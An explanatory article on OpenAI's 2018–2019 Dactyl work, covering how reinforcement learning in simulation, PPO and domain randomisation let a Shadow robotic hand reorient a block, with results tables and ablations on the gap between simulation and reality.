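# Reinforcement learning for robotic hands: OpenAI's Dexterity results and the limits of transfer from simulation

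## What is in-hand manipulation, and why is it hard for robots?

In-hand manipulation means moving or turning an object within the grasp of one hand, without putting it down. People do it when they roll a pen into a writing grip or turn a key in their fingers until it faces the lock. Many robots can hold an object, but far fewer can manipulate it this way. In 2018 and 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained neural networks in computer simulation and used them to control a physical five-fingered hand, which first turned a block to requested orientations and later manipulated a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained the networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error instead of following a plan that an engineer wrote.

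Turning a block shows why in-hand manipulation is hard. The block lies in an upturned palm with a different letter on each face, and the hand has to turn it until a chosen letter points up. A finger can push one side only as far as its joints allow. Then it has to let go and press somewhere else, and meanwhile the other fingers and the palm have to keep the block from sliding off. A quarter turn may take several such changes of grip. Roboticists call this finger gaiting. *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping* (Bicchi, 2000) describes it as using three or more fingers, with one at a time moving to a new spot while the rest keep manipulating the object.

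A robot with a simple gripper can avoid in-hand manipulation by putting the block on a table and picking it up again from another side. Bicchi points out that the repeated grasping and releasing takes time, and that an irregular object may have very few positions in which it rests safely on the table. To turn the object without letting go, a hand needs far more moving parts. Bicchi credits the roboticist Salisbury with the theoretical minimum of nine degrees of freedom (a degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or object can move). It takes three hard fingertips to restrain an object completely, and each tip needs three degrees of freedom to follow its contact point through space. That count assumes that the fingertips never slide, roll or lift. If they can lift, the hand can turn the object much further, but somebody has to decide which finger lifts and when.

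### The Shadow Dexterous Hand

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which is about the size of a man's hand and has been on sale since 2005. It has 24 degrees of freedom, compared with seven for a typical robot arm and one for a two-finger gripper that only opens and closes. Abuelsamen (2026) writes in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that such a gripper can hold almost any object but can reorient almost none of them.

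The motors sit in the forearm and pull on the joints through tendons, much as human forearm muscles do. Each of the 20 motors works an opposing pair of tendons, one to bend the joint and one to straighten it, for 40 tendons in all. Because 20 motors cannot drive 24 joints separately, the two outer joints in each of the four fingers share a motor. The middle joint always bends at least as far as the end joint, according to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification* (2025). Each finger can swing sideways through a total of 40 degrees, according to the same document, so it soon runs out of travel when pushing a block to rotate it.

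Tendons keep the fingers light, but they make the hand hard to predict. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, lists friction, creep and slack among the drawbacks, along with a non-linear relation between what the motor does and what the joint does. Nor does the hand let a programmer ask a joint for a push of a given strength: Shadow Robot states that force and torque control at the joints is not available. A controller can ask for an angle, and how hard the finger then presses on the block depends on what is in the way. Pei puts the price at more than US$100,000, so breaking one is a serious matter. (Hands have become much cheaper since. By 2026 one with 22 degrees of freedom cost about US$6,500.)

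Even a hand with 20 motors controls the block only indirectly, through the block's contacts with the fingers. Abuelsamen points out, drawing on classical theory, that a multi-fingered grasp has many more independent contact forces than actuators. The controller therefore can't control some of those forces. The fingers also hide the block from the cameras while they manipulate it.

### Planning needs a model

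The older approach is planning. An engineer supplies the object's shape, weight and friction and a geometric model of the hand, and a program computes where the fingers should go and how hard they should press. This theory works well for holding objects still. Its central concept is force closure, which a grasp has if its contacts can balance any external push or twist. But *Robotic Grasping and Contact*, a 2000 review by Bicchi and Kumar, warned that force closure does not guarantee stability, and that nobody had a friction model that was both manageable and accurate enough to predict slip. The review also observed that industry used robot hands almost exclusively to restrain objects.

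Turning the block is harder to plan than holding it because the fingers keep making and breaking contact. A fingertip can push the block but not pull it, and, as Abuelsamen explains, a different set of equations describes the motion each time a fingertip lands or lifts off. *Diffusion-Informed Probabilistic Contact Search for Multi-Finger Manipulation*, a 2024 planning paper, writes each combination of touching and lifted fingers as a string of ones and zeros, called a "contact mode". Five fingers give 32 modes, so a manoeuvre of six successive modes can take about a billion forms (32 to the sixth power), each with its own motion to compute. Most of these sequences drop the block. Even so, the planner assumes that the shapes of the hand and object are known and that everything moves slowly enough to ignore momentum.

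The more serious problem is that a plan can fail when the model behind it is wrong. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the paper on OpenAI's block-turning hand, notes in its survey of earlier work that planners of this kind need exact models of both hand and object, and that the robot typically carries out the finished plan without checking on the way. If the real block is a little more slippery than the modelled one, it may slide a few millimetres when the second finger lifts, so the third finger arrives where the block no longer is. Some systems replan as they go and others correct themselves by touch, which lets them recover from small errors. But they too need a reasonable model of how the hand moves, which is difficult to get for a hand with many joints and fewer motors.

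### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands for the hand, instead of working from a plan. To turn the block, the policy uses the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the goal. About twelve times a second, it outputs a small change in angle for each of the hand's 20 actuated movements. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and its commands are close to random at the start of training.

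The engineer's wishes enter through the reward, a number that scores each step. Andrychowicz and colleagues used

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

where d_t is the angle, in radians, between the block's present orientation and the desired one. A step that turns the block towards the goal earns the angle gained, and a step that turns it away costs the angle lost. Reaching the goal to within 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, earned 5 more, and dropping the block cost 20. A goal a quarter turn away (1.57 radians) was thus worth roughly 1.2 for the turning and 5 for the arrival, and one drop wiped out the earnings of about three goals. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total of these rewards, with later ones counting for somewhat less. Nowhere does the reward mention fingers. Which finger lifts, and when, is left for the training to find.

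It learns this by failing many times. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needs millions of samples, and it had used even more in other fields. In *Learning Dexterity*, a talk on the OpenAI project, Welinder (2018) said that such methods used experience on the scale of 5 million games, or about 500 years of play, and gave this as the reason they did not work in robotics. Learning to manipulate the block took the equivalent of about three years of practice in the simplest version of OpenAI's simulator.

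Training a real hand for three years would be impractical, because someone has to put the block back after every drop and the hand wears with use. Abuelsamen reports a durability test of another tendon-driven hand, the ORCA, in which the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps and sensor wires snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. OpenAI's team used its Shadow Hand only to test finished policies, not to train them, and still named breakage as one of its main difficulties. The wrist joint that carries the most load failed most often. Repairs took time and often changed the hand a little, so results from before and after a repair were not strictly comparable.

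### What a simulator gets wrong

The alternative is to practise on a simulated hand. A simulator is a program that computes, in very small time steps, how the hand and the block move under given commands. It puts the block back automatically, and nothing in it breaks. Many copies can run at once, so OpenAI's computers got through the three years of practice in about an hour and a half. The simulator also provides the exact position of everything in it, which no sensor on a real hand does.

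Simulation models contact poorly, and a hand relies on contact to manipulate objects. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the company's announcement of the block result, explains that its simulator, MuJoCo, treats all bodies as rigid, so it cannot represent the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons. The simulated hand had no tendons; the program applied torque directly to the joints. Better measurement can only partly fix this, because friction and damping are hard to measure and change as the hand wears, and no parameter setting can make a rigid fingertip deform.

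This problem affects hands more than other robots. A walking robot makes a few contacts with ground that is far heavier than itself, while a grasp involves many sustained contacts at once, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen describes how some simulators then produce jamming forces that don't exist in reality and vanish as soon as the object slides. In a benchmark he recounts, Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand-like arm around a capsule in four physics programs and looked for the longest time step at which the capsule stayed in place. Those time steps differed by a factor of 500. MuJoCo performed best, but its own developers ran the test, and they used simplified shapes.

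The reality gap is the difference between simulator and robot that makes a policy do worse on the robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the resulting difference in score. A policy can work on the robot even if the simulator is imperfect, because many simulator errors do no harm. But training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits errors in the physics. If the simulated fingertip holds the edge of the block slightly better than rubber would, a policy may come to depend on that edge, score very well in simulation, and drop the real block on the first turn.

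Zero-shot transfer is the strictest test of whether a policy trained in simulation works on a real hand. Engineers copy the policy from the simulated hand to the real one and run it with no further training. *UniBYD*, a 2025 paper on training policies for different robot hands, reports success rates above 95 per cent in simulation but an average of 62 per cent on the real robot for policies transferred this way.

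A real robotic hand therefore can't get enough practice to learn to turn a block. A simulator can provide as much practice as needed, but its physics is wrong where accuracy matters most.

### The field in mid-2018

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given orientation, unlatch a door and hammer in a nail. Reinforcement learning from scratch needed far too many samples for a real robot and produced odd, fragile strategies. Adding a small number of demonstrations reduced the training needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. Humans supplied most of the demonstrations in virtual reality, but the pen task, the only one of the four that is strictly in-hand manipulation, was too hard to demonstrate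 without a sense of touch, so the team used an already trained policy as the teacher. They tested the method only in simulation and wrote that success on hardware remained to be demonstrated.

Skills learned on real hands were much simpler. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) taught the skeleton of a Shadow Hand, driven by compressed air, to rotate a long tube filled with coffee beans. The program made a handful of attempts, fitted a simple linear model to how the hand and tube behaved near that motion, used the model to improve the controller, and repeated the process. It needed remarkably few trials, about 60, but each controller worked only when the tube started near its starting position in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable because a robot can learn only very simple policies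 from so few trials.

Kumar and colleagues also had a simulator of their hand and would have liked to start training in it. They judged this hard in practice because the simulated hand had to match the real one precisely, and the real one behaved inconsistently. Other groups had meanwhile transferred simulation-trained policies to drones, walking robots and fairly simple grippers by randomly varying the simulator during training (domain randomisation). According to Andrychowicz and colleagues, the earlier work that had produced promising in-hand manipulation in simulation had not attempted to transfer it to a real robot.

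## How did OpenAI's 2018 system learn to turn a block?

OpenAI's block-turning system, Dactyl, consists of two neural networks, which OpenAI trained separately in simulation and connected on the robot. The vision network estimates the block's position and orientation from camera images. The policy network uses that estimate to command the fingers. OpenAI could also bypass the vision network by putting tracking markers on the block, which let the team test the policy without errors from the camera-based estimates.

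The computer drew each goal at random from the orientations in which a face of the block points straight up (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). As soon as the block reached one goal, the computer drew another, and the hand continued from its current grip. To reach many goals in a row, the hand therefore had to finish each turn with the block in a position from which it could start the next.

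### One control step

The hand sat in a cage with 16 cameras around the palm, about 0.8 metres away. The cameras were part of PhaseSpace, a commercial motion-capture system that locates small blinking lights and was rated as accurate to about 20 micrometres. Each fingertip had a light that blinked in its own pattern. To track the block, the team used either more of these lights or three ordinary colour cameras about half a metre from the hand.

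Every 80 milliseconds, a computer read the tracking system and passed 22 numbers to the policy. Fifteen gave the coordinates of the five fingertips, three gave the block's position, and four gave the rotation still needed to reach the goal. The block's current orientation was accidentally left out, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this made little difference, since the remaining rotation provides much of the same information.

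The policy took about 25 milliseconds to compute its output. For each of the hand's 20 actuated movements, it gave a probability to each of 11 equal bins, which ranged from a large change of angle in one direction to a large change in the other. Choosing one bin per movement allowed 11^20 possible commands, or nearly 7 × 10^20. The team found that bins worked much better than letting the policy choose from a continuous range. One possible reason they suggest is that bins can represent more kinds of probability distribution. The usual continuous method gives each movement a bell curve, which has a single peak. If a firm push to the left or right would work but staying still would not, the curve may well peak at staying still, while bins can give both pushes a high probability.

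Each command specified how far to move a joint from its current angle, such as 10 degrees further. A second program, on another computer, added this change to the current angle and limited the result to the joint's range. It then drove the motors towards that target, pushing harder the further the joint was from it. According to the paper's main text, this low-level controller ran at roughly 1 kHz, but according to an appendix, it read the joint sensors every 5 milliseconds, or 200 times a second. At either rate, it made at least 16 corrections for each command from the policy.

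Dactyl sent the hand about twelve commands a second, or one every 80 milliseconds. OpenAI points out that this interval is well below human reaction time, which it puts at 150 to 250 milliseconds. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the earlier simulated Shadow Hand from which Dactyl's simulator was developed. That hand took 25 actions a second. When the team tried the faster rate on the block, training took longer and the real hand did no noticeably better. Timing also affected the results in another way: one engineer kept getting better results than everyone else with the same policy because his laptop was fast enough to hide a timing bug.

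### Why the policy had no sense of touch

The Shadow Hand measures both touch and joint angles, but OpenAI withheld both measurements from the policy because they were hard to simulate accurately. The fingertips of the time measured touch through the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon. That pressure rises when the finger presses on something, but it also depends on the temperature, the weather and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily compute whether a fingertip touches the block, but the balloon's pressure is much harder to compute. A policy trained on clean simulated touch would therefore receive quite different readings on the robot.

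The joint sensors, which detect the rotation of a magnetic field, were noisy and hard to calibrate. The low-level controller needed them, but relative commands reduced the effect of their errors. If a sensor always reads five degrees too high, the command "go to 40 degrees" puts the joint in the wrong place, but "bend 10 degrees further" still works because the starting angle and the target contain the same error, which cancels out.

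Dactyl turned a block of known shape without touch sensors, but it received the positions of the block and every fingertip throughout, so it could infer many contacts from geometry. This supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's conclusion that robots do not need touch to manipulate real objects. The team also reports that, in general, a few sensors it could simulate well worked better than many it could not, a result that reflects the limits of simulators as much as the value of touch.

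What a policy can sense also depends on the hand. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) later trained a policy for a similar block task on the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and a position encoder on each motor. Their policy does receive the joint angles, so it needs no markers on the fingertips. Shadow Robot has since changed its touch sensors. It now fits the thumb and index finger with tips that each contain 17 small magnets above magnetic sensors, although it still supplies their data uncalibrated.

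### What the reward adds up to

Dactyl's reward rises as the block turns toward its goal and falls by the same amount if it slips back, so these changes add up to the starting angle from the goal minus the final angle. For example, a block might start a quarter turn, or 1.57 radians, from its goal. The fingers turn it until 1.20 radians remain (+0.37), it slips back to 1.35 (−0.15), and a second push brings it to 0.38 (+0.97). The total is 1.19, the same as for a single turn from 1.57 to 0.38. Rocking the block back and forth earns nothing overall, so training doesn't favor policies that do it.

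Rewards are multiplied by 0.998 for each step of delay. At 12.5 steps a second, the bonus of 5 for reaching a goal counts as about 4.1 if the goal is eight seconds away, and the penalty for dropping the block 28 seconds from now is still half that for dropping it immediately. Training therefore discourages quick turns that leave the block near the edge of the palm, where it could soon fall.

This reward was more informative than the one used with the earlier simulated hand. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was −1 at every step until the block reached its goal and 0 while it was there, so a half-finished turn got the same reward as no turn at all.

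### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In PPO, many simulated hands follow the current policy while computers record every situation, command and reward. The program then adjusts the policy to make commands that turned out well more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats with the new policy.

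To judge whether a command turned out well, PPO needs an expectation to compare it with. A second network, the value network, supplies this by predicting the total discounted reward that will follow from a given situation. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is the advantage. In its simplest form, over k steps, the estimate is

Â_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

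where V is the value network's prediction and γ is the factor of 0.998. Say the prediction was 30, the hand then earned 0.3 over the next few steps, and the prediction at the end of them was 32.7. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 0.3 + 32.7 − 30 = 3, so the command did better than expected. Dactyl blended estimates over different numbers of steps.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far the policy may move at a time. PPO maximises the average of

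min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where ρ_t is the probability of the recorded command under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and ε was 0.2 for Dactyl. If the old policy chose a command with a probability of 10 per cent and its advantage was 3, raising the probability to 12 per cent lifts the term from 3 to 3.6. Raising it to 15 per cent still gives 3.6, so nothing is gained by going further. The limit is one-sided. If the advantage was −3 and the update made the command more probable all the same, the full loss counts.

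Without such a limit, several rounds of adjustment on the same recordings can make a policy much worse. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy.

Only the policy has to run on the robot, so the value network can use information that a real hand could not supply, which researchers call privileged information. This improves the value network's predictions, and therefore the advantage estimates used to train the policy. Dactyl's value network received 85 numbers, compared with 22 for the policy. They included the angle and speed of every joint and how fast the block was moving and spinning. These values were exact, whereas OpenAI added noise to the policy's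 inputs to imitate real sensors. The idea came from *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). In that work, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy on camera images and its value network on the simulator's full state, then used the policy to pick up and push objects with a real arm and a two-fingered gripper.

Both of Dactyl's networks were small by later standards. Each had one ordinary layer of 1,024 units followed by a layer of 512 units with memory (an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next). OpenAI gave the networks memory because the simulator's physics varied randomly between episodes, and a single set of positions does not show how heavy or slippery the block is.

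### A hundred years in 50 hours

A training episode began with the block on the palm in a random orientation. The simulated hand made 100 random movements, and if the block was still there, the policy took over. The episode ended when the hand dropped the block, spent eight seconds on one goal, or reached the fiftieth goal.

OpenAI ran these episodes on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each, a total of 6,144 cores. They sent the recordings to a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), which adjusted the networks and sent the new policy back. The whole system produced about two years of simulated experience per hour, or about 100 years in the 50 hours that the full training took. This was about 17,500 times faster than real time but less than three times real time per core, so the speed came almost entirely from simulating many hands at once. Each round of adjustment used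 a batch of 6.4 million steps, or nearly six days of simulated handling, which the cluster gathered in about half a minute.

Adding hardware sped up training, but less than proportionally. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their standard set-up reached 20 consecutive successes about 5.5 times sooner than one an eighth its size. Doubling the standard set-up brought the policy to 40 successes about 1.8 times sooner. This kind of cluster soon became unnecessary. Handa and colleagues trained their best policies on eight GPUs, with a simulator that runs thousands of hands on a single GPU.

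OpenAI emphasized that it trained the hand with the same algorithm and code it had used for the video game Dota 2, though the networks, settings and simulator were different. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, noted in MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) that finding the right network for a particular task takes a lot of human effort. Choosing which sensors to leave out also took human effort.

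### Replacing the markers with cameras

A robot that can handle only objects with lights attached is of limited use, so OpenAI trained the vision network to track the block without them. The network takes one image from each of the three cameras, processes all three with the same layers, and combines the results to estimate the block's position and orientation. Three views help because fingers often hide the block from one camera and a single view can be ambiguous.

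The training images were synthetic. The team ran the finished policy in simulation to collect a million situations, then rendered them in Unity, a video game engine, with random colours, lighting and camera positions. Early experiments also used real images, but these were hard to collect because any change to the set-up could make them useless, and the network trained on synthetic images alone did just as well.

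Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the network's average error on three sets of images. On new images from Unity it was 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimetres. On images from MuJoCo, whose rendering style was not used in training, it rose slightly to 3.2 degrees and 3.7 millimetres. On 992 real samples it was 5.0 degrees and 9.3 millimetres. The orientation error is small compared with the 23-degree tolerance for reaching a goal. The position error is more worrying, because it tripled between the Unity images and the real ones and exceeded the noise the policy had trained with. Part of it may come from the measurement of the true position, which relied on markers on the block that were slightly misplaced, sometimes hidden and read with a delay.

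A white background helped the camera version, as did wiping the block between trials to remove debris from the hand. The block had no markers, but the fingertips kept their lights, so the hand still had to stay inside its cage of tracking cameras. Markers remain in use. *FINGR* (2026), a system that solves a 2×2×2 cube with a real robot hand, tracks a tagged cube.

### Grasps that nobody demonstrated

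OpenAI trained Dactyl without human demonstrations, yet most of its movements looked sensible. This was not guaranteed, because Rajeswaran and colleagues had found a year earlier that learning without demonstrations produced odd, fragile strategies in simulation. Andrychowicz and colleagues recognised six grasps from a published classification of human grasps, including a pinch between two fingertips and a power grasp, in which the whole hand closes around the object. The hand also used finger gaiting, pivoted the block between two fingertips and relied partly on gravity to turn it.

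For delicate grips, the system usually paired the thumb with the little finger, where a person would use the index or middle finger. This is probably because the Shadow Hand's little finger has an extra joint in the palm, which Shadow Robot added so that the finger could meet the thumb. The other fingers don't have this joint. A policy copied from human demonstrations might well have missed that advantage. However, these observations come from watching the hand, not from measuring how often it used each grip or how much each one helped.

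### How many turns before a drop?

The team scored each policy by how many goals in a row it reached before the trial ended. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal, or reached 50 goals. They ran 100 trials per policy in simulation and ten on the robot.

| Policy | Median in simulation | Median on the robot | Mean on the robot | The ten robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
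| Markers on the block | 50 | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Markers on the block, wrist locked | 50 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 50, 43, 32, 29, 29, 28, 19, 13, 12, 9 |
| Cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 |

The drop from 50 to 13 understates the gap between simulation and the robot, because the cap cut short simulated runs that could have continued. At least half of the simulated trials with markers reached the cap, compared with one in ten on the robot.

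The figure of 13 is the median number of goals the hand reached in a row, in trials that the team stopped at 50. MIT Technology Review reported that the robot succeeded "just 13 out of 50 times", which wrongly implies a success rate of 26 per cent. Over the ten trials with markers, the hand reached 188 goals and failed at nine, a success rate of about 95 per cent per goal. The rate was about 97 per cent with the wrist locked and 94 per cent with cameras. Small differences in this rate become large ones over a run, and at 95 per cent, half of all runs end within about 14 goals. That is still far too many drops for most practical purposes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of a robot company, told the magazine that the system would not fit into industrial work any time soon.

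The team locked the wrist because the hand most often failed by dropping the block while tilting its wrist downwards. Training from scratch with a fixed wrist proved difficult, so the team trained the existing policy further. The new policy handled the block more deliberately, and its worst run reached nine goals, whereas four of the ten runs with a free wrist ended at six or fewer. Ten trials are too few to confirm this apparent improvement. The means differ by 7.6 goals, but the runs varied so much that the standard error of that difference is about 7. The team also tested the policies at different times, and repairs had changed the hand in between.

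Andrychowicz and colleagues call the loss from using cameras on the robot surprisingly small, but this result is also uncertain. The difference was 3.6 goals, again with a standard error of about 7, which is compatible with no loss or with losing half the run. The loss is clearer in the 100 simulated trials, where the median fell from 50 to 33. That comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of replacing markers with cameras, because the vision network had trained on images from Unity and the simulated trials used images from MuJoCo.

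## How does domain randomisation carry a skill from simulation to a real hand?

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physical properties during training. While Dactyl's policy was learning to turn a block, the program picked a new size and weight for the block, new friction for the surfaces and new damping for the finger joints at the start of each episode. The hope is that a policy that works on thousands of slightly different simulated hands will also work on the real one, whose exact properties nobody knows.

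### Training on many simulators instead of one

Let μ stand for the list of numbers that define a simulator, such as the block's mass and the friction of its faces. An engineer who trusts the measurements picks the best estimate, μ̂, and looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{τ | π, μ̂} [ Σ_t r_t ]

which is the average total reward over the episodes τ that π produces in that one simulator. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, set out the alternative. The engineer chooses a distribution ρ over values of μ and maximises

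E_{μ ∼ ρ} [ E_{τ | π, μ} [ Σ_t r_t ] ]

The inner average still covers a single simulator, and the outer one covers all the simulators that ρ can produce. Training doesn't require computing either average exactly. The program draws a new μ from ρ before each episode, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the policy using those episodes.

Training at a single estimate of the physics can favour a different policy from training across a range of values. Suppose, for example, that the best estimate of a friction coefficient is 1.0, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. A light, quick grip earns 10 points per episode if friction is at least 1.0 and loses 10 if it is lower, because the block slips out. A firm, slow grip earns 7 at any friction in the range. Training at exactly 1.0 favours the light grip, which then drops the block on a real hand with a friction of 0.95.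 Training across the whole range favours the firm grip, because the light one averages zero. Training across a range also discourages policies from exploiting errors in the simulated physics, since a trick that needs one precise value fails in most episodes.

If the real friction is 1.1, the firm grip gives up 3 points per episode. A policy with memory could avoid much of that loss by starting firm and loosening its grip if the block doesn't slip. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that the best policy for the randomised problem generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode. Sometimes memory is indispensable. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of simple linear systems that no memoryless linear controller can stabilise, although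 one controller with a short memory can stabilise them all.

### From random pictures to random physics

Some early successes came from varying the camera images used in training. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a small drone to avoid collisions using unrealistic images of nine simulated hallways with random wall textures, lighting and furniture. The drone then flew through two university buildings using a single camera, hitting something about once every 27 metres in one and every 14 metres in the other. It also flew into a reflective glass door, which was unlike anything in its training.

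Those flights don't show how much the random textures contributed, so Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately. They trained networks to mark the free space in an image and compared them on 620 real hallway pictures. The network trained on random textures beat those trained on fixed textures. It also beat a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the test buildings, so variety helped more than realism, at least on this task.

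In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) stated the underlying hypothesis that, with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may be one more variation to the network. They trained a network to locate objects on a table from pictures with deliberately unrealistic surfaces, using random plain colours, gradients and checks. On real webcam images it was off by about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation, and a robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures.

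The networks mainly tolerated the kinds of variation included in their training. When Tobin and colleagues left other objects out of the training pictures, the error barely changed on a bare table but rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres when other objects were present. Crude textures can work, but quality may still matter. In a similar test of locating a cube, *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found high-quality textures much more effective than computer-generated patterns. The better textures were also more varied, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from realism and how much from variety.

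Peng and colleagues applied domain randomisation to physics, training a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, many of them widely. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and joint damping from a fifth to 20 times. Without randomisation, a policy failed all ten trials on the real arm. With it, a policy of the same design succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials, and one with memory in 89 per cent of 28. The comparison somewhat favours randomisation, because the team had made little effort to match the simulator to the arm. A policy trained on a single well-measured simulator might have succeeded in some trials.

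The team then trained policies with memory, each with one source of variation removed from the simulation. Success on the real arm fell from 89 per cent to 64 per cent with fixed arm masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with a fixed time between commands, and 25 per cent without simulated sensor noise. Imperfect timing and sensing thus mattered at least as much as mechanical quantities such as mass and friction.

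### What OpenAI varied in 2018

Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the following values once per episode and kept them until it ended.

| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95 to 105 per cent of the modelled size |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50 to 150 per cent |
| Surface friction | 70 to 130 per cent |
| Joint damping | 30 to 300 per cent |
| Motor gain (how hard a motor pushes for a given error in angle) | 75 to 150 per cent |
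| Joint limits | shifted at random, standard deviation 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) |
| Gravity, in each of three directions | shifted at random, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |

Damping and motor gain are sampled on a logarithmic scale, so halving a value is as likely as doubling it when both results fall within the range. Gravity in a laboratory is constant, but changing it in simulation can mimic a tilted hand. A sideways pull of 0.4 m/s² has nearly the same effect on the block as tilting the hand by a little over two degrees, and a hand bolted into a cage may well be tilted by that much.

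The policy also received noisy measurements. Part of the noise changed at every step, like sensor jitter, and part stayed fixed for a whole episode, like the error from a badly placed marker. For the block's position, the fixed error had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and the changing error had a standard deviation of 1 millimetre.

Varying a parameter can't help with an effect that the simulator lacks altogether. OpenAI therefore added crude versions of several such effects:

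- **Delay.** For each motor, the program tossed a coin at the start of the episode. If it came up heads, all commands to that motor arrived one step late, or about 80 milliseconds. The length of the steps varied slightly too, and the program added noise to the commands.
- **Backlash.** When a motor that drives a tendon reverses, it first has to take up the slack, and meanwhile the joint doesn't move. The simulated hand had no tendons, so the program kept a running figure for the slack in each joint and cancelled commands until the slack was used up. OpenAI measured the amount of slack on the real hand and varied it around that value.
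- **Marker loss.** The tracking system sometimes lost a fingertip light. The program imitated this by freezing a fingertip's reported position for one second, with a probability of 0.2 per second. It also froze the position whenever another finger or the block came close enough to hide the light.
- **Random forces.** Now and then, the program pushed the block in a random direction, typically with about a tenth of the block's weight in each direction. In some episodes this happened about once every 80 seconds on average, and in others more than once a second. Each push faded slowly, losing half its strength in about five and a half seconds.

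The forces stand in for whatever else the simulator gets wrong about contact, whereas the other additions each imitate a particular fault. During training, the forces can move the block from where the simulated physics would otherwise leave it, so training should favour grips with some margin for error.

In the vision network's training images, the robot could be given any colour at random, but the hue of the block's faces stayed within 1 per cent of the measured value. This was presumably because the network needs the colours to tell the faces apart.

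### Taking the randomisations away

OpenAI tested which of these additions mattered by training policies with groups of them removed and running each policy ten times on the real hand, with markers on the block. The scores are consecutive successes, capped at 50.

| Training simulator | Median | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
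| No physics randomisation | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No added unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Nothing varied or added | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

With no randomisation in training, the hand failed to reach a single goal in six of the ten trials. Removing only the physics randomisation, or only the added effects such as delay and backlash, was almost as damaging. A policy trained with many weights and frictions still failed if it had not also been trained with those effects.

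Ten trials is a small sample, but the differences are large. The policy trained with all the randomisations averaged 15.3 more goals than the one trained without physics randomisation, with a standard error of about 5.5. The team also alternated between the policies on the same hand, so gradual wear could not favour one of them. However, OpenAI trained only one policy per condition, and another policy trained with the same settings might have transferred better or worse. It also removed randomisations in whole groups, so the table can't show whether, say, backlash mattered more than delay.

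The result for observation noise is inconclusive with markers, whose readings contain very little noise. With cameras, which are much less exact, removing observation noise from training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. That difference is suggestive but not decisive, at a little under two standard errors.

Randomisation also lengthened training from about three simulated years in the plain simulator to about 100 for the same performance. The extra time went into learning to turn the block under conditions that might resemble reality.

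In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar test on the vision network for the Rubik's Cube. They trained it three times with randomised images and three times without, and reported the best run.

| Vision network | Orientation error, simulated images | Orientation error, real images | Position error, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With randomisation | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.5 mm |
| Without randomisation | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.4 mm |

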